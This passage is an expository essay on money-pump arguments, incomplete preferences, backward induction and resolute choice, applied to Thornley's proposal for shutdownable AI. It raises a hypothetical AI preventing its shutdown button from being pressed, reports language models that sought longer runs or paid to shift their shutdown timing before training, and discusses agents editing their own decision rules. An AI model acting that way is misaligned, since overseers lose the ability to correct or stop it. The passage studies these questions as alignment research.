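Petersen calls this effect trammelling, and *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* examines when it occurs. Petersen and Eric Chen argue that it doesn't occur when the agent knows what choices lie ahead or can assign probabilities to them, because the agent picks a whole plan at the outset and could have picked any of the acceptable ones. They compare the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it hasn't come to prefer hay to water.

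That argument doesn't cover choices that the agent never considered. For these Petersen proves several results, all of which assume that no outcome depends on chance:

- If the unforeseen choices lead only to options the agent already knew about, its choices stay as open as before.
- If they bring new options, gaps can close. An agent that took B over A, and then unexpectedly gets an offer of A−, has to keep B.
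- If the agent's preferences are transitive, it can still go either way between options that it can't rank, provided nothing else is better than any of them.
- Suppose the options also fall into classes, with every pair ranked inside a class and no pair ranked across classes. Then at least one option from each class stays open, however many choices the agent faces.

In the example, the versions of A form one class and the versions of B another. The last result guarantees that the agent can always choose either the best A or the best B, the only pair that survived. So the rule never fully completes the agent's preferences, but it may leave only two of the 22 options open.

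The condition about classes also excludes most everyday gaps. Someone who can't rank accounting against music would probably choose accounting if it came with an extra $10 million. The better-paid accounting job is comparable with both ordinary accounting and music, so the two careers don't form separate classes. The condition fits Thornley's plan for AI systems much better, since he wants them to have no preference between being shut down sooner and later, whatever else differs.

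Wentworth objected in the comments that Petersen's approach "frontloads all the trammelling". If the agent chooses a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, the fact that it might have chosen another plan doesn't help. An AI system that happened to pick a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button might go on to prevent anyone from pressing it.

Petersen replied that no complete ranking can predict what such an agent does. Offered A, A+ and B, it takes A+ or B but never A. An agent that is indifferent between A+ and B could do the same. But if it is then offered A+, B and B+, the indifferent agent always takes B+, while the agent with a gap may take A+. Thornley's rule allows this even if the agent remembers the earlier choice. This is a good answer to the objection that the agent has become a utility maximizer. It doesn't settle the worry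 about the shutdown button. Petersen agrees that the choice rule isn't enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and Thornley's proposal adds other requirements for that.

### Wentworth and Lorell's contract

A stronger challenge is that an agent with gaps in its preferences would do better to fill them deliberately before it starts trading. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) illustrates this with two people who have to share a pizza. Four years earlier, Wentworth had argued that gaps like the pair's were harmless.

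| Topping | Utility for John | Utility for David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

Someone occasionally offers to replace John and David's pizza with another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Together they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have a gap between anchovy and each of those two. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They therefore stay with mushroom when the two swaps together would have given them pepperoni, which both prefer.

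They can fix this with a contract in which each gives up one veto. To make sure that neither loses out, they use chance to balance the two concessions. Suppose they expect 40 opportunities to switch from mushroom to anchovy and 20 to switch from anchovy to pepperoni. David gives up his veto, and John flips a coin once to decide whether to give up his. On average they make 20 switches of each kind, so they eat anchovy as often as before but have 20 fewer mushroom pizzas and 20 more pepperoni ones. Each gains 20 units of utility on average.

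The contract also gives them a joint utility function. If John gives up his veto, they rank pepperoni over anchovy over mushroom. If he keeps it, they rank pepperoni over the other two, which can have equal utility. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same method works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. An agent with no such set of three options can already be described by a utility function, so only utility maximizers have nothing to gain from a contract. If this is right, Omohundro's prediction holds for agents with gaps in their preferences even if nobody can money-pump them.

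Thornley replies that the gain depends on the veto rule, which is short-sighted. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule and expects both offers would go from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni without any contract. Wentworth and Lorell point out that their pair is oddly inconsistent, since it ignores the future when it trades but plans for it when it signs. They suggest that a far-sighted designer, or a process such as evolution, might set the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Thornley accepts that this could happen, but it differs from Omohundro's claim because the agent isn't repairing itself. A designer who wanted the gaps could also leave them in.

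He adds that commitment doesn't always help even a short-sighted agent. Suppose that half the time, taking B leads to an offer of A+, and the other half, taking A leads to an offer of B+. If the agent takes A with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability ½p + ½(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is. If offers of A+ come up 60% of the time, committing to B cuts the chance of a miss to 40%, while foresight would cut it to zero.

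Besides his objection about unexpected offers, Wentworth noticed that in all of Thornley's examples the agent doesn't mind keeping the gaps in its preferences but never prefers to keep them.

Thornley concedes this point, which may be the most serious one. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to resist having that preference reversed, since it would then choose Y. But an agent with a gap between X and Y has no such reason to resist acquiring a preference for X, because it is already willing to choose X. If it doesn't mind either way, it could complete its preferences just to avoid having to maintain a record and protect it from restarts. Thornley mentions an argument by Tim L. Williamson that agents with gaps will often want to keep them, because filling them would lead to worse choices elsewhere, but a short version of the argument didn't convince him. He has also considered training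 agents to value their current pattern of preferences, though he wouldn't want to rely on it.

### Training agents to have gaps

Researchers have since trained AI systems to have gaps in their preferences. Thornley et al. (*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, 2025) started with simple agents that collect coins on a small grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. The aim is an agent that has preferences between outcomes with the same shutdown time, but not between outcomes with different shutdown times.

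The agent plays the same game 32 times. In each round it can press a button to delay its shutdown, and it earns less for choosing a game length it has already chosen often. With two lengths available, the reward in round i is multiplied by 0.9 raised to the power a − (i − 1)/2, where a is the number of times the agent has chosen that length before. An agent that always picks the longer game earns only about 20% of the normal reward by the last round. It could avoid this by alternating, but the researchers prevent it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. The best it can do is choose a length at random and then collect as many coins as possible.

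This is nearly the reverse of Thornley's rule, which works only if the agent remembers. If an agent can't recall earlier rounds, they can't narrow its options. But when someone offered it A− in a money pump, it also wouldn't know that it had already given up A.

An updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a typical prompt, the model is writing a policy memo and can score 7 or 6 by the default shutdown time, or 10 or 8 if it asks for more time. Before training, Qwen chose a longer run with 99.5% probability and Llama with 79%. After training, these probabilities were 49% and 50% on kinds of task not used in training, and both models almost always chose the better result for a given length. If one of two results improved, an indifferent model would favour it. These models split their choices evenly between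 shorter and longer runs across prompts with different scores, which looks more like a gap in their preferences than indifference.

A harder test checked whether the models would give up some of their score to influence when they were shut down. In one case, a model has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can change the chances to 30% and 70%, but this lowers the scores to 3 and 8. The change raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, so a score maximizer would make it. A model that doesn't care when it is shut down should refuse, because it would score one point less whether the shutdown came early or late.

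| | Average probability of paying, before training | After training | Prompts where paying is the likeliest choice, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62% | 30% | 59% | 1% |
| Llama | 42% | 23% | 53% | 0% |

The models had never seen choices between gambles in this training, so the effect carried over to a new kind of problem. A model that always took its most likely option would almost never pay. The effect was still incomplete, because a model that sampled from its probabilities would pay about a quarter of the time.

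These experiments show that training can create gaps and that the gaps extend to unfamiliar tasks. They provide little evidence about whether the gaps last, because each test was a single fresh choice. The models didn't build up a record of refusals, go through further training for ordinary performance, or have a chance to change their own preferences.

Developers may push to remove the gaps. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent that doesn't care how long it runs will pass up longer runs even when they are far more productive. If a short game offers a coin worth 2 and a long game a coin worth 4, an ordinary agent collects 4, while an agent that picks each game half the time averages 3. If the long game's coin is worth 100, the averages are 100 and 51. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference, and measure usefulness only against the best an agent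 could have done in the game length it chose.

The agent loses nothing by its own preferences, since it doesn't consider the longer game better, so Omohundro's argument gives it no reason to change. Its developers do lose the other 49 points, and they can retrain the agent to get them. That retraining could remove Thornley's gaps even if no money pump does.

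## Looking ahead by backward induction

An agent with cyclic preferences gets little help from a record of past options, but it may do better by looking forward. In sophisticated choice, the agent uses backward induction, reasoning from the last offer back to the present.

### From the last offer to the first

In the standard money pump, a trader offers an agent C for A, then B for C, then A for B, charging $1 for each trade. An agent that starts with A and $100, and knows that the trader will leave at the first refusal, reasons as follows.

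1. At the third offer, the agent would hold B and $98. It prefers A with $97, so it would accept.
2. At the second offer, it would hold C and $99. If it took B, it would go on to take A, so its real choice is between C with $99 and A with $97. It prefers C, so it would refuse.
3. At the first offer, accepting therefore leads to C with $99, and refusing leaves it with A and $100. It prefers C, so it accepts.

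The agent trades once and ends up with something it prefers to what it had.

An agent needs to predict its own later choices as well as make a plan. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, a naive chooser, which simply aims for an acceptable outcome, still loses money. Every outcome in a cycle is worse than some other outcome, so he uses a lenient test of what is acceptable. An outcome fails only if some other outcome beats it and also beats everything it beats. A with $97 fails because A with $100 beats both it and B. B with $98 passes, so the agent may make the first two trades to get it. The agent then has to choose between B with $98 and A with $97. A with $100 is no longer available to rule out A with $97, which beats B, so the agent makes the third trade as well.

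The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz shows in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) that sophisticated choice blocks any pump of this kind, however many options are in the cycle and however many rounds the trader has planned. At the first offer, the agent compares what it has with a correct prediction of where accepting would lead. It accepts only if it prefers that outcome, so it can't end up worse off than it started. The residual loss is zero as long as the trader leaves after a refusal.

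### A trader who repeats the offer

Rabinowicz argued in 1995, as the philosopher Edward McClennen had before him, that foresight stops the money pump. In the autumn of 1997 he found a pump that foresight doesn't stop. The trader still makes three offers in total but repeats any offer that the agent refuses, so the agent's final holding depends only on how many times it trades.

| Trades | Final holding |
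|---|---|
| None | A and $100 |
| One | C and $99 |
| Two | B and $98 |
| Three | A and $97 |

The agent prefers each row to the one above it, even though the last row is worse than the first. At the last offer, no more offers will follow, so it accepts regardless of what it holds. At the second offer, it expects to make one more trade later whether it accepts or refuses. Accepting therefore leads to one more trade in total than refusing, which it prefers. At the first offer, it expects two more trades either way, so it is choosing between three trades, which leave it with A and $97, and two, which leave it with B and $98. It prefers the former, so it accepts.

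The sophisticated agent makes all three trades and loses $3, just like the myopic one. In the standard pump, refusing the second offer protected it because the trader then left, but here a refusal only leaves it one step further back in the cycle. Rabinowicz proves that the agent accepts every offer, however many there are, provided the payments never become large enough to reverse its preferences. With 99 offers, it would finish with A and $1.

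### Trusting oneself after a mistake

In 1987, the game theorist Ken Binmore raised a standard objection to this use of backward induction. To decide that it should accept the first offer, the agent has to predict what it would do if it refused. But if accepting is the rational choice, refusing is a mistake, and an agent that has just made a mistake may have reason to expect another. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, add that irrational choices could become a bad habit.

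Doubts like this can undo the calculation. Suppose the agent predicts that it would behave sensibly after refusing the first offer, but would foolishly turn down every later offer after accepting it. It then expects to end up with B and $98 if it refuses, or C and $99 if it accepts. The agent prefers B, so it refuses. Accepting would therefore be a mistake, which means the agent expects to behave foolishly only after making a mistake. Its expectations are consistent, and it need not make all three trades.

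The agent doesn't gain much from this escape, since it prefers the A and $100 it started with to B and $98. But the trader now has to give up B and can't be sure of a profit.

The objection also seems weaker for the kind of agent Omohundro has in mind. A person who has just chosen badly may have little evidence besides their record about what they will do next, but an agent that can examine its own decision procedure has better evidence and could treat one slip as an accident. Rabinowicz makes a similar point about short series of offers, in which a few lapses might not shake an agent's confidence in itself. But the agent makes all three trades because it is confident in its later choices.

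### Paying before anything has happened

The pump that Gustafsson and Rabinowicz devised, called the Upfront Money Pump, avoids the objection. The agent starts with A, and the trader leaves as soon as it accepts one of three offers:

1. It can pay $1 to keep A.
2. It can swap A for B, free of charge.
3. It can swap A for C, free of charge.

The agent pays a dollar for A at the first offer, even though it already has A, because it can predict its later choices. It would accept the third offer, since it prefers C to A. At the second offer, it would therefore be choosing between B and C, and it would take B. So the first offer is a choice between A with $99 and B with $100, and the agent prefers A to B by more than a dollar. It could have kept A and all its money by refusing all three offers.

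The myopic agent does much better. It sees no reason to pay for what it already has, refuses B because it prefers A, and then takes C for free. The sophisticated agent pays because it foresees what it would do later. Forbidding it to pay for what it already has wouldn't help. It would refuse the first offer, but it would still expect to take C if it waited, so it would swap A for B, which it likes less than A with $99.

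Some philosophers object that the agent never had the option of keeping A for free, because at the first offer it can't make its later self refuse C. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson agrees that paying seems rational given the agent's preferences. He criticizes the preferences instead, because their cyclic structure is why the agent can't rely on itself to keep A. That is fair, but the choice rule is part of the reason too. An agent that had the same preferences but refused every offer would have kept A and the dollar.

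To defend backward induction in this pump, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz assume only that the agent stays rational, and trusts itself to stay rational, as long as it has not yet made a mistake. They then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose the agent could refuse the first two offers without making a mistake. It would still be rational at the third offer, so it would take C. It would have known this at the second offer, where its choice was therefore between B and C. Since it prefers B, refusing was a mistake after all. So at least one of the two refusals must be a mistake.
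2. Now suppose that refusing the first offer is not a mistake. Then refusing the second must be one, and the agent, which is still rational at that point, would take B. It would have known this at the first offer, where its choice was therefore between A with $99 and B. Since it prefers A with $99, refusing was a mistake, which contradicts the supposition.
3. Refusing the first offer is therefore a mistake, and a rational agent with these preferences pays the dollar.

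The proof needs no assumption about what the agent would do after a mistake, because every choice that backward induction recommends in this pump ends the series. In the pump with repeated offers, accepting the first offer leads to more choices. If accepting might be a mistake, we can't tell where those choices would lead, so the same proof fails.

### How a dollar becomes a million

The same method can extract far more than a dollar. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A even when the preferred option costs a cent more, whatever the overall price. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz imagine a trader who begins with these offers:

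- A for $1,000,000.02
- B for $1,000,000.01
- C for $1,000,000.00
- A for $999,999.99

The price keeps falling a cent at a time until the trader offers A for 3 cents, B for 2 cents and C for 1 cent. If the agent refuses every offer, it keeps A for free. But it would rather have C for a cent than A for nothing, B for 2 cents than C for a cent, and so on up the list. It prefers every offer to the one after it, so it accepts the first and pays $1,000,000.02 for A, which it already owns.

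That list has more than 100 million offers, but a shorter one would ruin the agent in the running example. If the price starts at $99 and falls by $1 at a time, the agent pays $99 at the start and is left with A and $1. The myopic agent lost that much only after going around the cycle 33 times. The trader also never has to hand anything over, because the agent pays to avoid all the later offers.

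The philosopher Arif Ahmed has suggested repairing this kind of foresight with a rule that the agent should avoid, if it can, any option that might lead to an outcome it would not have picked from everything available at the start. The agent wouldn't have picked A with $99 when it could have A with $100, so it refuses to pay up front. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction still shows this refusal is irrational, and he builds another pump that works on an agent that follows Ahmed's rule.

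Suppose the agent has a ticket that gives it an equal chance of A, B or C. After the draw, the trader will offer to swap the agent's prize for one it prefers, at a price of $2, and the agent knows it will accept. The swaps turn A into C, B into A and C into B, so the agent would still have an equal chance of each prize but would have $2 less. It therefore pays $1 now to stop the trader from making the offer. Ahmed's rule doesn't help, because both of the results the agent can expect are worse than keeping the ticket and paying nothing.

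Foresight can also make an agent miss a gain. In *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001), an agent has A and knows that a trader will offer B for A, then C for B, and then A plus a dollar for C, and will leave if the agent refuses any offer. The agent could earn the dollar by accepting all three offers. But it would refuse the last one, because it prefers C even to A with an extra dollar. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with C, and it prefers B, so it would refuse that offer too. Accepting the first would then leave it with B, and it prefers A, so it keeps A. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reversed this problem to get the Upfront Money Pump, in which the agent pays at the start instead of missing a payment at the end.

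### Allais preferences

Agents whose preferences contain no cycle can also pay to avoid a later choice. The best-known cases involve the four gambles that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) sets out the gambles as follows.

| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
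| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, because they don't want to risk a certain million. They also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, because they will probably get nothing either way and gamble 4 has the bigger prize. But the two choices differ only in the last column, which is the same for both gambles in each pair. These preferences therefore violate independence, and no utility function fits them. Once the shared 89% cancels out, preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 requires

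0.11 · u($1 million) > 0.10 · u($5 million) + 0.01 · u($0),

and preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 requires the opposite.

In the simple pump for independence, someone pays a trader not to offer a sure million in exchange for a coin flip. Whether it works on people with the Allais preferences depends on whether they prefer a sure $1 million to a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, and those preferences don't determine this. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson adapts an argument by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa into a pump that works either way.

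Suppose someone with Allais preferences has a ticket that will give them gamble 3 if a coin lands heads and gamble 2 if it lands tails. After the toss, the trader will offer to upgrade gamble 3 to gamble 4, or gamble 2 to gamble 1, for $2. The person knows they will accept either offer. The table shows their chances before the toss.

| | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
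| Refuse either upgrade | 5% | 50% | 45% | None |
| Accept either upgrade | 5% | 50% | 45% | $2 |

The upgrades don't improve their overall chances. Since they expect to buy one anyway, they pay the trader $1 now not to offer it. They could have kept the ticket for free by refusing the upgrade.

A myopic person would buy the upgrade after the toss and lose $2, so foresight saves a dollar. But the myopic person's loss isn't certain, because upgrading from gamble 2 to gamble 1, for instance, might turn nothing into $1 million. The person who pays up front has a dollar less however the coin and the gambles turn out. Gustafsson argues in the earlier paper that even the myopic version reveals irrationality, because the person follows a plan with the same chances as another plan but slightly worse prizes.

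A defender of the Allais preferences could reply that getting nothing feels worse after turning down a certain million. If so, "nothing" in gamble 2 is a worse outcome than "nothing" in gamble 4, and the person may not be violating independence. The two rows of the table might no longer be equivalent either. This defence works only for people who would feel the extra disappointment and care about it.

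The losses from this pump are also harder to repeat. *Money pumping*, an online post on the mathematics of these schemes, distinguishes strong pumps, which return the victim to the same position so that the trader can start again, from weak ones, which make money only once per set-up. The agent that pays $1 to keep A still has A, so the trader can come back with the same list. The person with Allais preferences has to get another suitable ticket before the trader can repeat the pump. At these stakes, though, a single fee might be far more than $1, since someone who would pay $10,000 for either upgrade would also pay almost $10,000 to avoid the offer.

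### What foresight can and can't stop

Agents with the same cyclic preferences but different choice rules end up in very different positions after facing the money pumps. Each agent starts with A and $100.

| Pump | Myopic agent | Sophisticated agent | Agent that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A and $97 | C and $99 | A and $100 |
| Repeated offers | A and $97 | A and $97 | A and $100 |
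| Upfront, with a $1 fee | C and $100 | A and $99 | A and $100 |

Foresight is therefore a good defence only against some traders. Its residual loss is zero if the trader leaves at the first refusal, but it can be the agent's whole wealth if the trader keeps coming back or asks for payment first. Its advantage over refusing everything is that it lets the agent accept good offers, such as C for $1 in the standard pump. (Dougherty's deluxe pump defeats myopic and sophisticated agents alike.)

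The agent also has to know every offer that is coming. Suppose the trader runs the standard pump, and the agent refuses an offer and ends up with C and $99. The next day the trader unexpectedly returns and offers B for C, A for B and C for A. The agent looks ahead, takes B and refuses the rest. On the third day it takes A in the same way. It has then gone around the cycle and has A and $97, even though it reasoned correctly each day about the offers it knew of.

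Even if the agent knows that there will be three such days, it makes exactly one trade on each, because refusing an offer ends that day's offers but doesn't prevent trading on later days. The result is the same as in the pump with repeated offers.

If the agent doesn't know when trading will end, backward induction has nowhere to start. An endless series of offers can trouble even an agent with orderly preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson discusses a trader who keeps offering the agent more money. The agent can stop at any time and keep what it has gained, but if it accepts every offer forever, it has to return all its gains and pay a fee. Each offer looks worth taking. Gustafsson points out that an agent that expected to accept all the later offers would see that accepting the first leads to a loss, so it can't be rational to accept them all. Foresight therefore protects the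 agent from certain loss but doesn't determine when it should stop. Gustafsson only sketches an answer, which is to walk away with A at the beginning.

Even when the agent knows all the offers, the calculation can be very large. If all n offers arrive no matter how the agent responds, there are 2ⁿ ways to answer them. That is 8 for three offers, about a million for 20, and about 10³⁰ for 100. The pumps themselves require much less calculation. A series that ends at the first refusal, or at the first acceptance, has only n + 1 possible endings, so a computer can handle even the million-dollar list. With repeated offers, the agent needs to track only the number of offers and trades so far, which gives 5,050 situations for 100 offers. But an agent trading many different goods, where each deal affects the value of the others, may have no such shortcut. It would then have to look only a few offers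 ahead, and a trader could exploit it through later offers.

### How much an unlikely pump matters

The Upfront Money Pump seems unlikely to occur by chance. The trader has to know both the agent's preferences and how it makes decisions, since a myopic agent would refuse to pay and then trade A for C. The agent has to believe that the trader will offer B and C if it refuses to pay, and will go away if it pays. If it suspects that the trader will return tomorrow with the same list, it gains much less by paying the dollar. A persistent seller is easier to imagine, but few buyers know exactly how many offers they will get. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* criticizes such arguments for resting on very unrealistic assumptions, but doesn't conclude that cyclic preferences are acceptable.

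Gustafsson answers that a pump only has to be possible. He argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that there is no such thing as rational luck, so two people with the same preferences should be equally rational even if only one of them ever meets a clever trader. He responds similarly to the suggestion that competition between exploiters would drive down their prices, saying that their victims would still lose money.

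Rabinowicz, who discovered that foresight can fail, doesn't think that exploitability proves irrationality. He compares cyclic preferences to a case in which someone has good reason to distrust their own future opinions. Suppose this person thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody will brainwash them tonight, leaving them only 50% confident in some claim. They now think that, if this happens, the claim will still be 75% likely to be true. A bookmaker can sell them two bets today:

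- The first costs $1 and pays $5 if the brainwashing happens.
- The second costs $15 and pays $20 if the claim is true, with a full refund if there is no brainwashing.

Both prices are fair by the person's present opinions. If there is no brainwashing, they lose the $1 and get the $15 back. If there is, they make $4 on the first bet, but tomorrow they will think the second is worth only $10 and sell it back at that price, losing $5. They lose $1 either way, even though their distrust of their future opinions was reasonable. Foresight doesn't help if the bookmaker will offer tomorrow's deal whatever the person does today. They can't stop their later self from accepting it, so refusing today's bets gains them nothing, and a small bonus on each bet is enough to make them buy.

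He also describes a married couple who share their property. The wife prefers C to A and A to B, and the husband prefers B to C. A trader can get the wife to swap A for C, the husband to swap C for B, and the wife to swap B for A, charging for each swap. Neither spouse has cyclic preferences, and both may know exactly what is happening. Rabinowicz thinks that one person making decisions at different times can be in a similar position, where each decision is rational but together they guarantee a loss.

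The comparison isn't perfect, as he recognizes. The couple disagree, and the person who fears brainwashing expects their opinions to get worse, whereas an agent with cyclic preferences expects its preferences to stay the same. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson responds to a similar comparison by saying that an agent whose preferences stay the same should be able to coordinate with itself. But the sophisticated agent doesn't try to coordinate. It predicts its later choices much as it would predict another person's, and it pays the trader to avoid them. If it could rely on itself to refuse B and C, it would have no reason to pay, and it could keep both A and its preferences.

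## Sticking to a plan

An agent can rely on itself to refuse later offers if it adopts a plan and follows it even where it would otherwise have chosen differently. McClennen (1990) developed this idea as "resolute choice" in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A sophisticated agent, by contrast, predicts its later choices and picks a plan that fits them.

In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent can pay $1 to keep A, or wait for an offer of B or a later offer of C. This gives it four plans to choose from.

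| Plan | What the agent ends up with | What it must resist |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at the first offer | A and $99 | Nothing |
| Hold out for B | B and $100 | Paying $1 for A, which it prefers to B |
| Hold out for C | C and $100 | Taking B, which it prefers to C |
| Refuse everything | A and $100 | Taking C, which it prefers to A |

Each plan that avoids the fee requires the agent to act against its preferences once. The sophisticated agent pays because it expects to give in. A resolute agent can refuse every offer and keep A for free. If it faces the trader who repeats every rejected offer, it can plan to trade once and then stop. It then ends up with C and $99, while the sophisticated agent ends up with A and $97.

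### Plans that involve risk

McClennen was mainly concerned with agents that violate independence. Lotito works through one of McClennen's examples, taken from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. Suppose someone prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, but also prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. They can settle now for a 34% chance of $2,401, and $1 otherwise. If they go on instead, they have a 34% chance of getting to choose between the sure $2,400 and the 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, and otherwise they get nothing.

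| Agent | What it does | Its chances at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Goes on, meaning to gamble, but then takes the $2,400 | 34% chance of $2,400, otherwise nothing |
| Sophisticated | Settles now | 34% chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 |
| Resolute | Goes on, and gambles as planned | 33% chance of $2,500, otherwise nothing |

The myopic agent ends up a dollar worse off than if it had taken an option it turned down. The sophisticated agent avoids this loss, but only the resolute agent gets the odds that all three agents liked best at the start.

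The same thing happens with the Allais preferences. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa imagined an urn with 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. Someone who draws a white ball chooses between a sure $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Someone who draws an orange ball gets a prize they know in advance.

If the orange prize is nothing, planning to gamble gives a 10% chance of $5 million, and planning to take the million gives an 11% chance of $1 million. People with Allais preferences plan to gamble. If the orange prize is $1 million, they plan to take the million, which guarantees that they get $1 million. But once they have drawn a white ball, they face the same choice in both cases. If they consider only what they can still get, they will choose the same way in both and abandon one of their plans, whereas a resolute person will carry out both plans.

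Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gave such people a reason to do so. When the orange prize was nothing, they ran an 89% risk of getting nothing. He argues that this risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", and not in the sense of being irrelevant. Let V measure how much a person likes a whole set of chances. After drawing a white ball, they should still compare

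V(89% nothing, 11% gamble) with V(89% nothing, 11% $1 million),

and not V(gamble) with V($1 million). They made the first comparison before the draw, so the answer can't change. This breaks Decision-Tree Separability, because the choice depends on a branch of the tree that they can no longer reach.

Machina's approach also stops the pump in which a trader charges $2 to upgrade whichever Allais gamble the agent's ticket produces. Buying the upgrade however the coin lands would leave the agent with its original chances and $2 less. An agent that still takes the coin toss into account will therefore decline at least one of the upgrades, and it has no reason to pay $1 up front to avoid the offer. But Machina's defence is about risk, and the Upfront Money Pump involves none, so the defence gives an agent with cyclic preferences no reason to turn down C.

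### Why would the agent keep its plan?

McClennen doesn't think that adopting a plan is enough to oblige an agent to carry it out. According to *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (Rabinowicz 2014), he wants the plan to be a reasonable compromise between the agent's earlier and later preferences, one that benefits the agent at every stage. In *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, Adrian Piper adds that the benefit comes from saving resources that the agent values both when it plans and when it acts.

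This fits the Upfront Money Pump well. At the third offer, the agent still has its hundredth dollar only because it keeps its plans. It could do better by taking C, but if it had expected to do that, it would have paid at the start.

The compromise is harder to find in the $2,400 example. Suppose the same draw would have decided both options. If the resolute agent reaches the second choice, it has to gamble, though it would now prefer the $2,401 it could have had for certain. If it doesn't get there, it has nothing, though it could have had $1. Either way, it will wish it had settled, unless it still counts the risk it has run, as Machina recommends.

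In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson distinguishes six ways to be resolute and rejects them all as answers to money-pump arguments. The Conservative Approach doesn't help here, because it lets the agent drop a plan whenever it prefers to. The other five would all keep the agent to its plan when it is offered C.

The most direct way to stick to a plan is to act against preference. At the third offer, the agent refuses C even though it prefers C to what the plan will give it. Gustafsson objects that this is irrational, because the agent's preferences already reflect everything it cares about. One could reply that following the plan is better than never having had one. Gustafsson answers that this was a reason to adopt the plan, but that the alternative to following it at the third offer is C, which the agent prefers.

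Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that an agent's choices should be judged by its more basic desires rather than by its preferences between whole outcomes, which can misrepresent those desires. On this view, an agent that wants money can rationally act against a preference at a crucial moment, or change it temporarily, and otherwise keep its cyclic preferences. Only an agent that also wants stable dispositions to choose has reason to give up the cycle.

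A developer can write a program that carries out its plans, whether or not doing so is rational, and Gustafsson's objection is no reason to expect the program to stop. The objection does help predict what an agent will do if the agent can rewrite its own decision procedure partway through. Before the first offer, the agent has reason to keep the instruction to follow plans, since it would lose a dollar without it. At the third offer, it has reason to delete the instruction, since doing so would get it C. A self-modifying agent is therefore reliably resolute only if its plans also cover changes to itself.

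An agent could avoid this conflict by revising its preferences when it adopts the plan, so that it prefers A when the trader offers C. Gustafsson thinks this only confirms the case against the original preferences. He also points out that the original pump didn't include the option to revise them. If we add that option, we can attach a cost to it. An agent that would lose $2 by revising its preferences will pay the trader $1 instead.

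This second point does affect prediction, but the answer depends on how hard it is for the agent to change its preferences. A person may find it very hard to stop wanting C, while a program that can edit its preferences might change one for ten minutes and restore it when the trader has gone. That is a much smaller change than the self-repair Omohundro expects, since the agent's cyclic preferences return.

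Removing the later options would make the agent's preferences irrelevant. Gustafsson replies that people who have made a plan can still break it, and that any device for binding oneself is an extra option that may have drawbacks. The first reply doesn't apply well to an AI system whose developers have installed a lock, or to one that has handed A to a custodian until the trader leaves. Gustafsson could fairly say that such a system faces a different decision problem, because it can no longer take B or C. But someone predicting its losses needs to know which problems it will face. The lock also blocks honest offers for A, which is an obvious drawback.

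The last two approaches give the agent a motive to stick to its plan. It might have a second-order preference, a preference about how it acts on its other preferences, that might outweigh its wish for C. Gustafsson objects that anything that affects what the agent wants overall belongs in its ordinary preferences. This seems right, but the objection is to how the motive is described, and the agent turns down C under either description.

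Following his advice leads to what he calls the Fine-Grained Approach, in which outcomes include whether the agent kept its plan. The agent then prefers A with the plan kept to C with the plan broken. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about keeping the plan for its own sake, because the agent's reasons for adopting it no longer apply at the third offer. He says the same about a preference for not being money-pumped, since by then the lost chance of a better deal is a sunk cost.

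His argument about the second preference is stronger, for a reason that also matters for prediction. Suppose the agent hates being pumped but doesn't care about its plans. It refuses to pay the dollar. After that, nobody can pump it in this series, so its aversion has no further effect. Because it would take C at the third offer, it takes B at the second and ends up with B, which it likes less than A with $99.

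An agent that cares about keeping its plans doesn't have this problem. Developers may be able to train a system to value keeping its commitments, even if Gustafsson is right that it shouldn't. But a large enough payment would then get it to abandon a plan. If it values keeping a plan at $5 and prefers C to A by $3, it will refuse C alone but accept C with an extra $3.

### Deciding on the offers together

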